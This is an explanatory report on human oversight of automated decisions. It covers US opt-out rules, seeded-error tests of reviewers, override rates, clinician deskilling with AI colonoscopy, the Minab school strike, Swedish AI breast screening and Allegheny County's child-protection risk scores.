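A low appeal rate is not evidence that an organisation's decisions are good. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often without human involvement. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 of the fully automated findings made from 2013 to 2015 and found that 93% were wrong. By then, the state had taken wages or tax refunds from many people.

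### Which US rules are in force

Few American rules give people a human alternative. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What a person gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law on AI in video interviews | In force since 2020 | The employer must ask for consent before AI analyses the video | No right to another kind of interview |
| New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools | Enforced since July 2023 | Notice of the tool and instructions for requesting an alternative | The employer does not have to provide one |
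| Illinois amendment on AI in employment | In force since January 2026 | Notice of AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and protection from discrimination | No right to opt out |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Duties start on 1 January 2027 | A right to opt out of some significant decisions, including on loans, housing and jobs | A business can often offer an appeal to a person instead |

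California's rules will not cover a decision if a person with authority to change it properly considers the system's output and other relevant information. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included an appeal with human review where feasible, but legislators postponed its February 2026 start. Anyone relying on it should check the current text and start date.

A rule in force may still have little effect. In 2024 Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for the notices that New York City's law requires and found only 13. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, but employers decide whether their tools are covered, so an applicant cannot tell whether a notice was required.

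### Should people have a right to a human alternative?

The main argument for such a right is that every automated system fails for some people, who cannot always predict or prove the failure. A labourer with worn fingerprints can be refused grain through no fault of their own, and a better explanation of the failed match would not get them the grain. Some people also have reasons to refuse a system that works perfectly, such as not wanting the government to collect their face data. If they can refuse only by giving up flying or medical care, their consent means very little.

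The most obvious objection is cost. Suppose 2% of the benefits agency's 10,000 daily claimants ask for a caseworker to decide their claim without AI. If each caseworker can decide 20 claims a day, the agency needs ten on duty. If 20% of claimants ask, it needs 100. The right is cheap when few people use it, but an agency cannot know in advance how many will. Everyone who pays for the service also shares the cost, including people who are content with the AI.

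Human decisions can also be less accurate. In an Australian experiment published in 2014, passport officers compared photos with people in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else and rejected 6% of those that showed the right person. If airport officers do no better, more impostors will get past them than past good software. A weak identity check puts other people at risk, whereas a patient who refuses an accurate diagnostic tool mostly bears the risk alone. TSA allows the manual check, so it evidently considers the risk tolerable at present.

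Speed is a fair objection to the human route when a person needs time to think, but a poor one when the organisation has failed to staff that route. Suppose the agency gets 200 requests a day but employs only eight caseworkers, who together can decide 160. After 50 working days, 2,000 people are waiting, and a new claimant faces a delay of more than two weeks while the AI answers at once. Claimants who need the money will give up and accept the AI. Requests then fall to 160 a day, and the agency can cite the drop as a reason to cut more staff.

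A right to a human alternative would not stop this decline on its own. The law or the agency's rules would also have to set a maximum wait, and the agency would have to publish how long each route takes and how often each route's decisions change on appeal. If caseworkers also handled a share of ordinary claims, the agency would have spare capacity when requests for a human rise.

The objections are strong enough to rule out a right to avoid AI in every setting. A hospital cannot reasonably keep a second scanner for patients who object to how the first one builds its images. The objections are much weaker for identity checks, medical notes and job interviews, where people did the work without AI until recently and many still can. Where the alternative is impractical, the person still needs someone who can correct a wrong result before they lose a job, a treatment or a month's income.

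## Testing whether oversight works and keeping it from weakening

An organisation can staff a human review and give the reviewers authority without knowing whether they catch anything. Someone has to test the review to find out, and keep testing it because people, caseloads and software change.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether an organisation meets rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act. One is a checklist, which covers whether the overseer has been trained and knows about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

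Checklists take few resources but are hard to complete. An item on training, for example, raises further questions about which skills it should cover, how recent it should be and how long a shift it should prepare people for. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement can pass, because an organisation can always justify its approach afterwards as the best possible. Empirical tests give real evidence, but they require people who know how to run studies, and a result from a hiring department may not apply to a hospital. Neither method works well where there is no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once.

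Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. But an arrangement can clearly pass every item and still fail. The doctors in Pakistan, for example, would have met the training requirement. Where a wrong decision can do serious harm, it is safer to run the test regardless of the checklist result.

Several cheaper tests fall between these two.

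| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | Who is responsible, and what training they had | Whether anyone does the work |
| Try the controls on a dummy case | Whether an override or stop takes effect | Whether staff would notice a reason to use it |
| Analyse the logs | Minutes per case, override rate, who never overrides | Whether the decisions were right |
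| Plant known errors | The share of those errors that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Recheck a sample of accepted outputs | How many errors remain after review | Rare errors, and errors the second checker also misses |
| Compare outcomes with and without the arrangement | Whether people are better off | Which part of the arrangement made the difference |

### A seeded-error test

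A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places among real cases. Airport security has used this method for years. Software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the weapon. Anthropic also ran a seeded-error test when it replaced one of each person's permission prompts with a dangerous command.

If the benefits agency plants 20 wrong decisions among a day's cases and reviewers catch 14, the estimated hit rate is 70%. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the reviewers might be missing half of all errors or only one in seven. If they catch 10 of 20 the following year, the agency cannot say that they have got worse, because a difference of that size could easily be chance.

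Planting more errors narrows the range for the estimated catch rate. If reviewers catch 140 of 200, the range is about 63% to 76%. Reviewing 200 cases at 3 minutes each takes only ten hours, but someone also has to write 200 believable errors.

If ten of the 20 seeds went to careful reviewers who caught them all, and ten went to careless reviewers who caught four, the total caught would still be 14. The agency needs about 20 seeds per person to estimate each of the 84 reviewers' hit rates even roughly. It could give each reviewer one a day for 20 working days. That would raise the share of outputs each reviewer sees that are wrong from 1% to about 1.8%. People find errors more easily when errors are common, so the measured hit rates would be slightly too high.

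The test also needs correct cases, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch every planted error. The agency can include 100 outputs that it has already confirmed as correct and count how many the reviewers change. If they change five, the estimated false-alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. The agency needs both this rate and the share of planted errors caught to work out whether review does more good than harm.

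Finally, the agency should track each seeded error through to its final outcome. If reviewers overrode 14 wrong decisions but the system had already sent three of the letters, only 11 of the overrides stopped a wrong letter from going out to a claimant.

### Planting errors that resemble real ones

Errors planted to test reviewers should copy mistakes the system has actually made, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them. A reviewer will notice a monthly income of £200,000 on a benefit claim, but catching 14 errors like that is little evidence that they would notice a redundancy payment the system has counted as salary. Appeals, complaints and rechecks of old cases will supply examples, but only of errors that somebody eventually found. Reviewers will probably do worse on errors that nobody has found.

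Seeded cases must also look ordinary in every other way. If the invented claimants have no earlier correspondence, or all their files arrive at nine in the morning, reviewers will learn to recognize the test cases instead of looking for the errors.

Planting errors in live work can hurt people. If a hospital altered the AI's output on 20 real patients' scans and reviewers caught 70% of the errors, about six patients might get a wrong result. It is much safer to use an old scan with a confirmed diagnosis under a test name, or an invented claimant whose payment the software blocks. If a tester does use a real person's case, someone who knows the right answer must always correct the error before the decision takes effect. In some work, such as emergency surgery or choosing military targets, only a simulation is acceptable.

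Even a harmless planted test case takes reviewers' time away from real cases. Planting a few on busy days is a reasonable compromise, because testing only on quiet days would avoid this problem but measure reviewers at their best.

The agency should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when. Managers should not discipline anyone over a single month's score, since a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors may be no worse than one who catches 16. Staff have to remove the planted cases from the records afterwards so that they don't distort the agency's statistics.

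### What a 2% override rate means

Override rates are popular because software counts them automatically, but a 2% rate can come from an excellent system or from reviewers who barely look at the outputs. In each row of this table, reviewers override 200 of 10,000 outputs.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Caught | Correct outputs overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive reviewers | 100 | 90 | 110 | 10 |
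| Good system, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 15 | 185 | 85 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 850 |

The hit rate on seeded errors is the measure that separates attentive from inattentive reviewers. Attentive reviewers would catch about 18 of 20 seeded errors and inattentive ones about three, so even a small test is enough to tell such different groups apart.

To learn how good the system is, which seeds cannot show, the agency needs a second person to recheck a random sample of accepted outputs without seeing the first decision. A sample of 300 would contain about 26 errors from the poor system and between zero and three from the good one. The recheck alone would make the second row look fine, because inattentive reviewers let few errors through when the system makes few. Their inattention would show up only after an update or a new kind of case made the system worse.

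A change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate falls from 6% to 2% just after an update, the system may have improved. If it falls gradually over a year with the same software and similar cases, the reviewers have probably changed.

### How oversight weakens

**Habituation.** People look less carefully at a system that is usually right. Testers, for example, rejected fewer permission prompts as a long session went on. In an eye-tracking experiment described by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across videos of the bowel when software marked suspicious spots. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that professional pilots in older flight-simulator studies made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though the information they needed was in front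 of them.

Much review work gets reviewers into the habit of expecting to find nothing wrong. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of breast images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Planting errors and promptly telling reviewers whether they caught them may help, because it gives them something to find.

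**Rising caseloads and staff cuts** both reduce the time reviewers have for each case. The benefits agency's 84 reviewers have 3 minutes per case. If cases rise by 30%, that falls to about 2 minutes 20 seconds. If the agency also cuts the team to 60, it falls to about 1 minute 40 seconds. An auditor with a checklist would see nothing wrong, because no written procedure has changed. The agency should record the minutes available per case every month, and treat its last measured hit rate as out of date once those minutes drop noticeably.

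**System changes** can make reviewers' training obsolete even when the system improves. Some breast-screening software scores each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older version with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and the newer version to 93.5%, so the share scoring below 10 halved, from 12.9% to 6.5%. A radiologist who had learned how far to trust a score of 8 from the older version would have to relearn this for the newer one.

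The update helped with some cancers but not with those that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, of which about 45% got the top score both before and after. A hospital cannot predict from a provider's announcement which errors an update will remove, so it should repeat its seeded test after each major update.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The remaining cause of decline is loss of skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

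In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

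This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. The main alternative explanation is workload. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre UK that tiredness or hurry might explain the result, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Osmani added that three months is a very short time for doctors with 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have changed their habits instead.

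The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain. Zhou also notes that nobody recorded how long doctors spent looking. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number per examination did not change.

Another figure in the study suggests that the decline was not purely a loss of unaided skill. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%, even though the software has raised detection by several points in many trials. Something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI, though the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance.

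A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

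| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about five points. Inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

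Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Attention might drop while AI is part of the routine and recover once it is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose AI fails one morning, because its doctors will have used it the day before.

The usual remedy is regular practice without the system, just as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. But in the Polish study, doctors' performance dropped even though they did 47% of their examinations without AI in the later period, far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule. Either the drop was mostly not a loss of skill, or practice alone does not prevent such a loss. Hospitals should therefore hold unaided sessions and measure how well doctors do in them.

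### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026, the first day of their war on Iran, US and Israeli forces used Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, as they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. One strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ.

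A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check that each target was legitimate.

The pace is only part of the explanation, because many people can check targets at the same time and staff can prepare some targets before a war begins. If a careful check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 checks take 500 hours. A large military could presumably find the 21 people needed to finish them in a day, working around the clock.

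Press reports describe a failure that started much earlier. US planners believed the site was an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Semafor reports that public information showed a school there and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

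Three sources told CNN that the target-development software carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, an alert that staff could ignore was too weak a control. The software could instead have blocked the site from being added to a strike list until someone had looked at a recent image.

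Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the Minab strike. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly lists reliance on Palantir's system as a cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target (cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Semafor's sources blame people, and David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision.

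These accounts can all be true. The software may have recommended a target from old data that some people had failed to update, and another person may have approved it. In that case, having a human in the loop did not help.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. Investigators submitted them to US Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides.

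Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the AI compares targets with recent images or public maps, but if it relies on the same outdated database, it will confirm the same mistakes more quickly.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is among the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together in routine care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

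*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cancers each arrangement missed. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
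| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women with a false alarm | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists' reading work also fell by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion*. The hit rate rose while the false-alarm rate stayed the same, so readers were not simply flagging more women.

The benefit may be smaller than the first row suggests. Per 100,000 women, the AI arrangement found about 140 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 21 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next round without harm from the delay, and some might never have caused illness. MASAI did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

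The study tested the arrangement as a whole, so its results cannot show how much of the gain came from the software's marks and how much from sending the riskiest scans to a second reader. They also do not show how radiologists will perform after ten years with the software.

In MASAI the radiologists could see the AI's result, which might have swayed them. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. This approach protects the readers' independence but loses the time savings.

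### Child protection in Pennsylvania

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score that software calculates from county records. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, which created an accidental seeded-error test with realistic errors and workers who did not know they were being tested.

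*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A likely reason is that the workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. The study does not show that they caught every wrong score, or that children were safer as a result. Deliberately giving workers wrong scores for real families to test them would be unacceptable.

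### Comparing the four arrangements

| | Minab | Polish colonoscopy | Swedish screening | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes of planning instead of hours or days | 74% more examinations in a similar period | 44% less reading work | Workers assess reports one at a time |
| Information | Reportedly years out of date | A live view of the bowel | The full images and the AI's result | The caller's account and county records |
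| Authority | A person probably made the final decision | The doctor decides | Radiologists decide | Workers decide, sometimes with a supervisor |
| Independence | Reviewers apparently relied on the same old data | No AI on some days | Readers saw the AI's result | The caller's account did not come from the software |
| Feedback | Findings unpublished after nine months | Laboratory tests confirm growths found, not those missed | Follow-up reveals missed cancers | Limited when workers do not investigate |
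| Fallback | Slower planning by hand | Unaided examination, possibly weaker | Two readers for every scan, if enough are available | Decisions without a score, as before 2016 |

People had the authority to disagree in all four cases, so the information they had explains more of the difference in results. Swedish radiologists and Allegheny's call workers had good evidence beyond the software's score. The reviewers of the Minab target apparently did not, and extra time would have helped them only if they had used it to get a newer picture.

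It is less clear that independence matters, since the Swedish readers did well even though they saw the AI's result. Time probably matters, but the Polish figures do not separate its effect from that of AI. Four cases with known outcomes cannot prove which condition matters most, and the arrangements differ in many other ways.

Feedback has a practical advantage over the other conditions because it can reveal when one of them has failed. Sweden's follow-up would have exposed a rise in missed cancers even if every radiologist had felt confident. A benefits agency can get similar feedback by rechecking old decisions, including those nobody appealed, and telling reviewers what they missed.
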